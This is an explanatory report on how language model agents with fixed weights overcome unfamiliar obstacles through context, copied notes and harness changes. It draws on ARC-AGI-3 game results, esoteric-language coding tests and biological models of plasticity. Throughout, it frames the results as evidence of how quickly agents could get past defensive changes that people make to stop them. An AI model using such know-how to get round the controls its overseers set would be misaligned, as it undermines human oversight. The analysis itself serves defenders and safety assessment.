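# How far language model agents adapt to new obstacles without changing their weights

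## Adjusting within a lifetime and changing what copies inherit

A language model agent is a computer program that works through a task step by step, using a language model to decide what to do next. The model takes in and produces text. Other software turns some of its output into actions, such as running a command or opening a file, and returns the results to the model as text. People use agents to write code, operate websites and test the security of computer networks. Agents run into obstacles such as a failed command, a changed password or a game that comes without its rules. They often get past these obstacles even though the model itself has not changed since its developer finished training it.

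How far an agent can adjust without changing its weights matters to people who want to stop it, because it affects how long their defences last. A change to a system may hold for months if getting round it takes a newly trained model, but for less than an hour if the existing agent can find a way round.

### Weights, context and harness

Training sets a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds to input. A large model has billions of them, and changing them usefully takes further training. A *fixed-weight agent* is one whose weights are not updated during a given test or deployment. Its *context* is the text available to the model at one moment, including its instructions, past actions, their results and any notes it has reopened. The *harness* is the software that gives the model its context, runs its tools and controls what stays in memory. Because context length is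 limited, a harness may replace a long history with a summary, which engineers call *compaction*. The same weights can score quite differently under different harness settings.

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, write an agent's behaviour as a policy, π_θ(· | c), which gives each possible next action a probability. θ stands for the weights, c for the context, and the dot for any possible action. For a model of a given design, experience can therefore alter behaviour in two ways, by changing c or by changing θ.

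Suppose an agent runs a command to release some software, and the system returns a message that releases now need a ticket number. The message is added to the context c, which makes the agent far more likely to look for a ticket number at the next step, even though the weights θ haven't changed. This is *in-context adaptation*, a change in behaviour that comes from the context or the agent's working files while the weights stay fixed. If the agent writes the new rule to a file and the harness loads that file the next week, the adaptation outlasts the session, still without any change to θ. The older term *in-context learning* usually refers to cases where the context contains worked examples or past attempts at similar tasks.

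An agent can use experience placed in its context on the very next task, without any training. But the context has limited room, so new experience leaves less space for old, and every added page requires more computation. Experience stored by updating the weights takes up no room in the context, but the updates require a lot of computation, and an update that helps with one task can hurt another.

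Mirtaheri and colleagues measured how much an agent gains from replaying past attempts in its context and from updating its weights. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, 109 tasks in four environments: a code repository, a suite of file-handling apps, a simulated science laboratory and a financial database. The agent met related tasks one after another, and the researchers scored it on each task before it could learn from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier ones. Without memory, it succeeded 28.8% of the time. Replaying past attempts with the weights frozen raised this to 49.4% under the best rule for choosing which attempts to keep. The best method that only updated weights reached 37.0%, and the best combination of the two reached 51.6%. The best replay rule raised success from 15.6% to 53.2% in the laboratory, but only from 28.5% to 32.7% on the database, where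 memory led the agent to skip, increasingly often, the test queries it still needed to run before submitting an answer.

Adding more context does not help indefinitely. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama models increasing numbers of worked examples from a test that involves sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories. The smaller model's accuracy rose steadily, then levelled off at roughly 50 to 70 examples per category (3,850 to 5,390 in total). Shuffling the same examples changed accuracy by 2–3%. Extra examples improved machine translation only slightly, presumably because training had already covered the task well. Upasani and colleagues conclude that examples help most when they contain task-specific information that is new to the model. This suggests that examples are more likely to help an agent facing an unfamiliar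 rule than one that lacks a skill.

### Plasticity and heritable change

Biologists have long distinguished two ways that living things adapt to changed environments. The first is *phenotypic plasticity*, which *Climate change and timing of avian breeding and migration*, a review of research on birds, defines as the ability of one genotype (a set of inherited genes) to produce different phenotypes (observable traits) in different environments. Behaviour counts as a trait, so a bird that lays its eggs earlier in a warm spring without any change in its genes is showing plasticity. The second is heritable change, a shift in the genes that a population passes on. It is usually slower because it takes generations and can act only on the genetic part of the variation.

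Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, combine plasticity and genetic evolution in one model. They consider a trait, such as laying date, and an environmental variable, such as temperature, that changes at a steady rate. For each unit of environmental change, the best value of the trait shifts by B, and plasticity shifts each individual's trait by b. Genetic evolution makes up some of the remaining difference, but the population's average trait still trails the best value by a constant distance. If that distance is so large that deaths exceed births, the population dies out. The fastest change the population can survive rises as b gets closer to B.

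Suppose the surroundings change once and the best trait value moves by 10 units. Individuals with unchanged genes adjust by 6, which leaves 4 units for heritable change to supply. Until it does, the population lives 4 units away from its best value, which could be a minor problem or could wipe it out. In the models of sudden change that *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* reviews, the largest shift a population can survive depends on its starting size, its growth rate, its genetic variation and how sharply fitness falls with distance from the best value.

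The figure of 6 is also ambiguous because it comes from one measurement at one size of shift. Plasticity might cover six-tenths of any shift, as in the straight-line responses that Chevin and colleagues assume for simplicity, and a shift of 20 would then leave 8 units uncovered. Or 6 might be the most that plasticity can cover, in which case a shift of 20 would leave 14. Chevin and colleagues expect many plastic responses to level off in extreme environments, since body size and metabolic rate cannot keep changing indefinitely, and they note that little is known about responses outside the usual range.

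Great tits show how important plasticity can be and how hard it is to identify. Vedder, Bouwhuis and Sheldon (2013), in *Quantitative Assessment of the Importance of Phenotypic Plasticity*, fitted a population model to 51 years of records and found plasticity crucial to the birds' survival under current climate projections. Laying dates have moved earlier by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1960. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* finds this trend compatible with strong selection, while the researchers who ran the field study think plasticity can account for it. Improved behaviour alone does not show whether plasticity or selection produced it, and the same is true of an agent that does better this month than last.

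### Where the comparison with agents strains

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) treats a model's weights as its DNA and calls changes in output that come from the context phenotypic plasticity. It describes output as a function of the weights, the user's query, and the documents and instructions loaded with the query. On this reading, a fixed-weight agent that adjusts is like a bird adjusting to a warm spring, while a retrained model is like a population whose genes have shifted.

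An agent can pass on much of what it learns through copied files, whereas a bird cannot do this for its chicks with what it learned about this year's weather. The agent's notes, tools and harness code are all files, and whoever starts a new copy can include them. *Synergy* (2026), a design for general-purpose agents, proposes that strategies and routines one agent learns in use should pass to new instances when appropriate. Every descendant then starts with what was first an in-context adaptation. For agents, a *heritable change* is therefore any lasting change that new copies start with. It is always worth checking whether such a change is in the weights or in the copied harness and files.

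Changes outside the weights can have large effects. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which coding agents rewrite their own harness after studying records of earlier attempts. The agents sometimes compare one agent's failures on several tasks, and sometimes compare a failed attempt with a different agent's attempt at the same task. The system archives the rewritten versions, and later rounds start from them. With the weights of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B unchanged, success on Polyglot, a coding benchmark of 225 tasks, rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. With the same harness, a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached 96.9%, a kind of transfer between sets of weights that has no close parallel in animals.

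HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account of work by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, lists Lamarckian inheritance, the passing on of acquired traits, among the reasons AI systems could evolve faster than organisms. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) calculate how much faster this inheritance makes adaptation. In their Darwinian case, each individual's behaviour stays fixed, and a population adapts only because better-suited individuals multiply. The rarer those individuals are at the start, the longer adaptation takes, with no upper limit, and it never happens if there are none. In their Lamarckian case, each generation closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap and passes its progress on, so adaptation doesn't depend on better-suited individuals being present at the start.

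With λ at 0.6 and the ten-unit shift, the first generation ends 4 units short. If each generation's adjustment is copied to the next, the second ends 1.6 units short and the third 0.64. With plasticity alone, the adjustment isn't copied, so every newcomer starts 10 units away, adjusts by 6 and finishes 4 short.

Lo and Zhao's rule, however, favors the learner by assuming that learning always heads in the right direction and closes the same share of whatever gap is left. Their λ also combines two quantities that need to be kept separate here: how much an individual can change within its lifetime and how faithfully that change is passed on. If an agent stops 4 units short because it ran out of time before finding some piece of information, successors that start from its notes may well close the gap. If it stops because the model cannot do the reasoning that the obstacle demands, its notes may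 leave every successor stuck at the same place, and only different weights, or perhaps a tool that does the reasoning for it, would help.

The single scale is also a simplification, because many obstacles that agents meet are all or nothing. A server, for example, either accepts a key or refuses it. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* supplies a vocabulary, and Lo and Zhao supply a model of inheritance. The further step is to take a *defensive change* (one that defenders make to a system, a rule or access to a resource in order to stop an agent) and subtract what a fixed-weight agent can absorb. This step is an inference from Chevin and colleagues' biology, and it is useful for sorting evidence but not for making numerical estimates.

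An agent's copies can inherit a change without AI systems evolving in the full Darwinian sense, with uncontrolled copying, variation and selection. One person copying a folder of notes to a new agent is enough. Whether full Darwinian evolution is close is disputed. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defend their warning about it against a critic who agrees that it would be dangerous but thinks they overstate how close it is. Since copied notes can already pass on a change, there is good reason to accept the proposal of Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, that risk assessments examine the whole system around a model as well as the model.

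### Four questions to ask of any study

An agent's *adaptation range* is the set of obstacles it can overcome with fixed weights and a stated harness, budget and number of attempts. Researchers often report failures that seem to mark the limit of this range but have other causes. They can avoid most of this confusion by asking four questions.

In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment, the agent with the top score of 51.6% also updated its weights as it worked, so the relevant figure for in-context adaptation is 49.4%. Observations of commercial products need more caution than laboratory tests, because a company can replace the model, and therefore the weights, without changing the product's name.

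If training covered an obstacle, an agent that overcomes it may be recalling a solution rather than adapting. The code repository in Mirtaheri and colleagues' tests is public, for instance, so a model could have seen it before. Prior training also makes failures harder to interpret. An agent may break a new rule because training taught it the opposite habit or because it could not work the rule out, and these problems may need different remedies.

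A third check is whether the agent was also tested without memory. Agents often get several attempts, and repetition alone makes success more likely. An agent that solves a task 28.8% of the time by chance variation will solve it at least once in five independent attempts about 82% of the time, even if its memory is wiped between them. Only a matched run without memory can show how much of an improvement came from experience.

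The last question, whether a better harness or a newer model would have passed, is the hardest to answer from a published paper. One success is enough to prove that the obstacle is within some agent's range, but a failure proves only that one set of weights fell short in one harness and on one budget. Before Liu and colleagues' agents rewrote its harness, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B failed about half of the Polyglot tasks, and a tester might have blamed the model. The plateau that Upasani and colleagues found comes from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model released in 2024. Their larger model did better with few examples and then lost accuracy at the largest number, so even within one study the point at which added context stopped helping differed between models.

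## Unfamiliar games without instructions

A video game without instructions is a good test of in-context adaptation, because a player can find out how it works only by acting and watching what happens. In March 2026, the ARC Prize foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 handmade games of this kind. The best language models then scored below 1%. By December, one of them had reached 100%, using a harness that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

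### The games and the score

The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and picks one action per turn. The available actions vary between games but include at most five keys, an undo button and a click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning, and the game changes only when the player acts. In one game, cd82, the player has to work out that one key turns a bucket, another dips it in paint, and the aim is to recreate a pattern in the top left corner. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that general knowledge would help as little as possible.

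ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public, with ten people per game, and kept only the games that at least two people finished on their first encounter. The foundation says that humans score 100% because people have solved every game, but OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48%.

The games come in three groups. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and keeps another 55 fully private for its competition. The public games are easier, and developers can study them in advance. ARC Prize deliberately gave the private games different mechanics. It also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves, to show how little a public score may mean.

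The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people needed. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by their action counts and takes the middle one as the human baseline, h. If an agent finishes the level in a actions, its level score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Only moves in the game count as actions, not thinking or running code. If the baseline is 20 actions and an agent takes 50, the ratio is 0.4, which is squared to give a level score of 16%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the game's score and the fifth for 5/15. An agent that finishes three levels at this pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 16%, or 6.4%. Even flawless play on those three levels would score no more than 40%. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on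 a level, when it could score at most 4% on that level.

The benchmark score is the average over all games, and it combines whether an agent finishes the levels with how few actions it takes. An agent that finished every level in twice the baseline number of actions would score only 25%. The score can therefore understate the danger for a defender who wants to know whether an agent will get past an obstacle at all.

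### From below 1% to 100%

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that frontier AI scored 0.26% at the benchmark's launch on 25 March. ARC Prize soon changed the scoring, which had used the second-best human on each level as its baseline. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this baseline let one unlucky early choice dominate a player's score. Under the revised rule, the four leading models at launch scored between 0.10% and 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published on 1 May, found that these two newer models did no better.

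Scores then rose fast. The July figures in the table come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the results the foundation released on 4 December. ARC Prize's policy excludes public-set scores from its official leaderboard, so the table should contain only scores on semi-private games, although the news reports do not name the set.

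| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
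| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The Standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. According to ARC Prize, it lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness adds the memory features that each company built for its own models, such as keeping private reasoning between moves and compacting long histories.

ARC Prize began to report the two separately in September, and the earlier scores come from what was then its only official harness. It described that harness consistently from spring to autumn, writing in April that the model's visible reply carried over to the next turn and in September that the model's chosen notes did. The software could still have changed in smaller ways, and the July scores may not have been produced under equal conditions. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested GPT-5.6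 Sol through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If it did, part of Opus 5's lead came from the harness.

The weights differ in every row, so most of the rise down the Standard column comes from newer models. Within a row, the model stays the same, and letting it reuse more of its own earlier work raises the score by roughly 30 to 48 points. These gains measure in-context adaptation much more directly than the rise down the column does.

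Training may also have prepared the newer models for this kind of game. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason to suspect this, based on an earlier benchmark in the series whose puzzles encode colours as numbers. Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the numbers to the correct colours although the prompt did not include the mapping, which suggests that such puzzles were common in its training data. Developers could also train models on thousands of generated games that resemble the 25 public ones. A model would still have to discover the rules of each hidden game, but it might start with much better habits for doing so.

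### Where the early models went wrong

For its May analysis, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 playing public games. Staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

The most common fault was identifying what an action did without working out its purpose. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had observed another key dip paint. It never combined the two into a plan to recreate the target, and it scored zero.

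Both models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, a game about combining keys, for the bat-and-ball game Breakout, and spent its actions testing ideas from Breakout. Prior training did harm here, because a slight visual resemblance led the model to assume a complete but false set of rules.

Winning a level could mislead a model too. In ka59, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character, a mistake that didn't matter on that level. The second level required it to push shapes into matching places, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on targets to "fill" them until the run failed. Experience in the context made the agent worse at the next task, as with the financial database in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment.

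The two models had different weaknesses. Opus 4.7 tended to settle early on a theory and act on it even when it was false. GPT-5.5 came up with more ideas, including correct ones, but did not commit to them. In ar25, a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The evidence on GPT-5.5 comes from a special run that prompted it to describe its thinking, because it returned no reasoning in the normal test.

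The models' trouble in these replays came partly from the software around them, so the replays alone don't show that the models were unable to form and keep a theory of an unfamiliar game.

### Why memory mattered

Staff at OpenAI read this analysis, looked at how GPT-5.6 Sol was playing, and traced much of its confusion to the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that models like Sol write out private reasoning before they answer. On each turn, Sol received the current grid, a record of its past moves and some brief notes. It reasoned about what the objects might be and what to try, then returned an action. The harness kept the action but discarded the reasoning. On the next turn, Sol could see which key it had pressed but not the plan or insights behind the move, so it had to work the game out again each turn.

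The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold about 42 grids. A person takes about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of vc33, one of the public games. By the end of that level, the harness would have dropped the messages from its start, and it would have dropped the tutorial long before.

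OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning in context from turn to turn (*retained reasoning*), and it used compaction instead of dropping the oldest messages. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about one-sixth as much text. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI reports that each setting helped but gives a score only for the two together.

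OpenAI had an obvious interest in a better result, and some later comparisons were loose. The Decoder compared OpenAI's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI's figure comes from the easier public games. The Opus 5 figure seems to come from the semi-private games, since The Decoder also says Opus 5 quadrupled the previous record, which fits Sol's 7.8% on those games. If so, the two scores are not a fair basis for deciding which model was better.

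In his reply, which The Decoder also reports, Chollet ruled out harnesses built to beat the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that were open to every customer and not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He granted that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

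ARC Prize's own tests in September confirmed the effect on semi-private games. The foundation ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. With the Standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, which let Astra build on its earlier thinking, every level scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, so the effort setting made little difference.

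The same explanation may also account for an odd result in those figures. With the Standard harness and reasoning switched off, Astra scored 35.2%, twice its score at low effort. A model that cannot reason in private may put more of its working into its visible reply, which the harness carries forward. ARC Prize does not offer this explanation, and nobody appears to have tested it.

ARC Prize continues to publish both kinds of score because they have different uses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, and ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to manage with it. But anyone deploying an agent can choose the harness that works best. The Provider Adapter score is therefore a better guide to how far a given set of weights can adapt, though it is still only a lower limit. An estimate made in July from Sol's official score of 7.8% would have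 been far too low for what the same weights could do.

### How GPT-6 Astra learned the games

Astra's notes show what successful adaptation looked like. ARC Prize found that, under the Standard harness, the model invented a compact notation for each game, something between algebra and computer code. One entry, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn, the player's position, that it was carrying nothing, and its direction. Other entries listed each control's coordinates and effect, or a sequence of changes to make. Other models had kept similar notes, but Astra's were more precise and held more information. Notes like these address the most common fault in the May replays because they connect each observed effect to a rule and each rule to a plan.

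At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline counts only people who finished the level, so it is a stricter standard than the typical tester. ARC Prize observed that once a frontier model has worked out a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. If this pattern holds outside games, an obstacle that depends on a hidden rule will stop such an agent until it discovers the rule, and hardly slow it after that.

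Astra was expensive to run despite its advantage in actions. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The better harness did reduce Astra's cost, which was $40,705 at the same effort level with the Standard harness.

In a research harness called PRO-LONG, where Astra could also write and run code, it built its own tools. For tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat, predict the guards' patrols, and check its predictions against what happened in the game. It did all this while playing one game, with its weights fixed. A new copy of Astra that received these programs would start with the maze's rules already worked out.

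### Harnesses that people built for the games

Some teams built that kind of structure into the harness. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes Schema, which makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything so far, and test plans in it before making a move. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. The comparison slightly overstates Schema's advantage, because the team reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher effort level and kept the better result. Several other systems on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* reached 99% or more on the public games in July, one of them for $400. One of these systems, Retrodict, requires the model to show that a proposed rule accounts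 for the recorded history before it can use any actions to test the rule.

These results prove that the weights could support near-perfect play on those games. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar games, because the harness designers could study the public set. Such gains can also carry over unevenly. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. NVIDIA (2026) announced that its AVO system had raised Claude Opus 5 from a 30% baseline to 100%. But *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists AVO's result as a self-reported score on the public set, while the 30% matches Opus 5's official score. Some of the 70-point rise may therefore come from testing on easier games.

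ARC Prize's competition is a cleaner test of purpose-built systems. Entrants submit a complete system, which has nine hours to play games the entrants have never seen, using one graphics processor and no internet connection. These limits rule out the large commercial models. A small neural network won a 2025 trial run with three hidden games, scoring 12.58%. It learned which actions changed the picture and then searched widely for a win.

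By 30 June 2026 the three leading entries all used open-weight language models, and ARC Prize describes how each kept track of a game. The Duck, from the research company Tufa Labs, ran Qwen 3.6, a model with 27 billion parameters (weights), and let it explore the game by writing Python code. When the context filled up, the harness deleted the oldest messages. Reki, in second place, showed pictures of the board to Gemma-4-31B and had it rewrite a short memory of its reflections about every ten steps. The third entry, forge, was similar but had extra components for proposing several actions and choosing among them, and it did best with those components switched off. Tufa Labs also found that handmade tools made its model perform worse, and it credited its progress to better base models and to giving the model images as well as text. The Duck did well even though its harness, much like the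 official one, discarded the oldest messages, so memory may not fully explain how well agents do.

The system in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) best isolates learning through context and files. It runs a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with 176 billion parameters. Each agent tests its ideas about a game in short batches of actions, then writes the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and any reusable scripts to files, which remain when its context fills up. The system does not train its weights on the test games. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, which shows results on hidden games separate from the 25 public ones.

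After six of the nine hours, one of Frieder's selected entries switched to a version of the model that had been trained on recordings of earlier play with reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. These weights were ready before the test began and were not updated during the hidden games. The result therefore shows that a system can do well on hidden games while learning from them only through context and files. It is unclear how much the extra training contributed, because the paper's abstract gives no separate figure for it and does not specify whether the run that scored 75.56 used the new weights.

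Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the final competition with 72.56%. Frieder's higher number is consistent with this, since Kaggle, the website that hosts the contest, normally ranks final entries on different hidden data from the data behind its public leaderboard. No one has claimed the $700,000 grand prize, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* reserves for a score of 100%. Still, in nine months, open models running on one graphics processor went from far behind human players to roughly three-quarters of the maximum score. Defenders would already be wrong to assume that only the largest commercial systems can learn unfamiliar rules.

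It is less certain how far this carries over to other obstacles. In its September report on Astra, ARC Prize cautions that ARC-AGI-3 has a narrow scope and format, and its games have deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals. In these games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and no one changes the rules to stop the agent, so once the agent has confirmed a rule, it can rely on that rule for the rest of the game.

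## Rules and languages that training did not cover

ARC-AGI-3 hides the rules of its games, but people can play them without special training. Other obstacles are fully documented but still hard, because they demand a skill that the model had little chance to develop in training. Programming languages are convenient for studying this because a researcher can keep a problem the same, change only the language, and see how well the model still solves it.

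### The same problems in stranger languages

Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short programming problems for *EsoLang-Bench* and asked five models to solve them in five *esoteric* languages, which people invent as puzzles or jokes rather than for practical use. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that act on a row of memory cells. Befunge-98 programs are laid out on a grid that the computer can move through in four directions. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Unlambda does everything by applying functions to other functions. A Shakespeare program reads like a play.

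All five languages can in principle express anything that Python can, so a problem that is solvable in Python is still solvable in them, but the model has had far less practice with them. In May 2026, the code-hosting site GitHub listed 684,596 projects tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare. The five languages also have almost no commercial use, so developers have little reason to train models on them.

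Every prompt included a manual for the language. One of the researchers wrote correct solutions to most of the problems using only the manuals and an interpreter, the program that runs the code, so the manuals held enough information. A solution counted only if it passed all six tests exactly.

One of the easiest problems is to read two whole numbers and print their sum, so that "5 7" gives "12". This takes one line of Python. A Brainfuck program reads one character at a time as a code number, so "5" arrives as 53. One model's first attempt was `,>,[<+>-]<.`, which reads two characters, adds their codes and prints the character that matches the total. Given "5 7", it adds 53 for the "5" to 32 for the space and prints the letter U. A correct program has to skip the space, handle minus signs and longer numbers, and turn the total back into digits.

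Leading models score 85–95% on HumanEval and MBPP, two standard tests of Python coding, but the five models tested scored 0–11% in the esoteric languages. The gap is wider when the problems are identical. The models with published Python and JavaScript scores solved at least 98.8% of the same 80 problems in those languages. The best esoteric result was 9 of the 80, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, and no model solved a problem above the easiest of the four difficulty levels. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the programs usually ran but often did the wrong thing. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of GPT-5.4's programs failed before they started running.

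Sharma and Chopra then added three solved problems to the prompt. Average accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points (p = 0.505). A difference at least this large would turn up about half the time if the examples had no effect.

This is weaker evidence against learning from context than it may seem. Most problems stayed unsolved with or without examples, so the statistical test had little power to detect a difference, and GPT-5.4 did improve in Befunge-98, solving 7 problems with examples and 2 without. The paper's main text says that the examples gave away no answers to the scored problems, but its appendix lists examples from the scored set, including the addition problem above. If the appendix is right, a model could have solved 3 problems in each language by copying, yet no model solved any in Whitespace.

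The score of zero in Whitespace may be partly due to formatting. Models kept adding English introductions and formatting marks, even when told not to, and the test's interpreter rejected any program with visible characters. Whitespace interpreters normally ignore those characters, but the spaces between the English words would still have corrupted the program.

### Letting models run their code

Models did better when they could see what their programs did. In Sharma and Chopra's most successful set-up, software ran each program and returned the expected output, the actual output and any error message, and the model could revise its work up to five times. GPT-5.4 then solved 9 problems in Befunge-98 and 5 in Brainfuck, compared with 2 in each language without feedback or examples. Part of this gain probably came from having more attempts, since GPT-5.4 solved 7 problems in Befunge-98 and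 3 in Brainfuck when it had eight independent attempts and no feedback. Adding a second model to criticise the failed programs did not improve the results further.

Coding agents, which can edit files and run code as they work, at first scored only slightly higher. In March, Sharma and Chopra reported on their project page that OpenAI's agent Codex had solved 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems, the highest score in any of the languages at the time.

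In June 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra reported far higher scores in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They tested six agents on the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in order, kept its files from one problem to the next, and could run code without limit. It could submit up to three solutions per problem and was told only how many hidden tests each solution passed. Two of the models had also been in the earlier prompt-only tests. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each solved, using the best prompting method for each language.

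| Language | GPT-5.4, prompted | GPT-5.4, agent | Kimi K2.5, prompted | Kimi K2.5, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 5 | 79 | 0 | 4 |
| Befunge-98 | 9 | 80 | 2 | 5 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 80 | 0 | 25 |
| Shakespeare | 2 | 80 | 1 | 2 |

The same model, at the same reasoning setting, went from almost complete failure to almost complete success. The agent set-up helped Kimi K2.5 much less. Of the other agents, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%, Sonnet 4.6 66.3%, GPT-5.4 mini 32.5% and Haiku 4.5 24.7%. All six agents score within 6.6 points of one another on SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test of repairing Python software. A defender therefore could not have predicted these differences from those scores.

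GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 often succeeded by writing Python programs that generated Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code, instead of writing the unfamiliar language directly. This is called *metaprogramming*. On the addition problem, Opus first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, and the program failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-character output passed every test. Python let it name memory cells and reuse working pieces of code, whereas anyone writing Brainfuck by hand has to remember what each cell holds.

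When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus solved 27 instead of 64. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python for writing the generators. GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score rose from 5 with prompting to 29 in an agent's workspace, and to 79 when it could also use a familiar language to generate the code. The move to the workspace combined several changes, including unlimited test runs and files that last from one problem to the next.

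The researchers also tried passing the strategy on to weaker agents. Written advice to build generators, reuse parts and test them had little effect. A small library of working Python code, drawn mainly from Opus's sessions and containing no solutions, raised the number of Brainfuck problems Sonnet solved from 12 to 64 and the number GPT-5.4 mini solved from 5 to 53. People can pass this improvement on to Sonnet and mini agents by copying files, without changing their weights. Haiku could not make use of the same files, improving only from 4 to 7, and probably needs different weights.

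Allowing more test runs also helped only some agents. Opus solved more problems as the limit rose from 3 runs per problem to 30 and beyond, while Haiku still solved almost none. If this carries over to real systems, a private configuration language would slow a strong agent mainly when the agent cannot run code in it.

The gap has therefore closed for the strongest agent on four of the five languages. Nobody appears to have published scores on these problems for models released since June, but GPT-5.4's average of 99.7% leaves newer models almost no room to improve. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, published in October, reports progress in COBOL, Fortran and Visual Basic, which also have less code for models to learn from than Python does. That progress came with newer models, so it is evidence of better weights, not in-context adaptation.

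### Representing a pattern without using it

An agent with an interpreter can discover its mistakes by running code. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model must learn a new meaning only by reading. Their task, *adaptive world modelling*, starts from a hidden map that places 16 or 25 common words on a grid or along a line. The positions are unrelated to the words' usual meanings.

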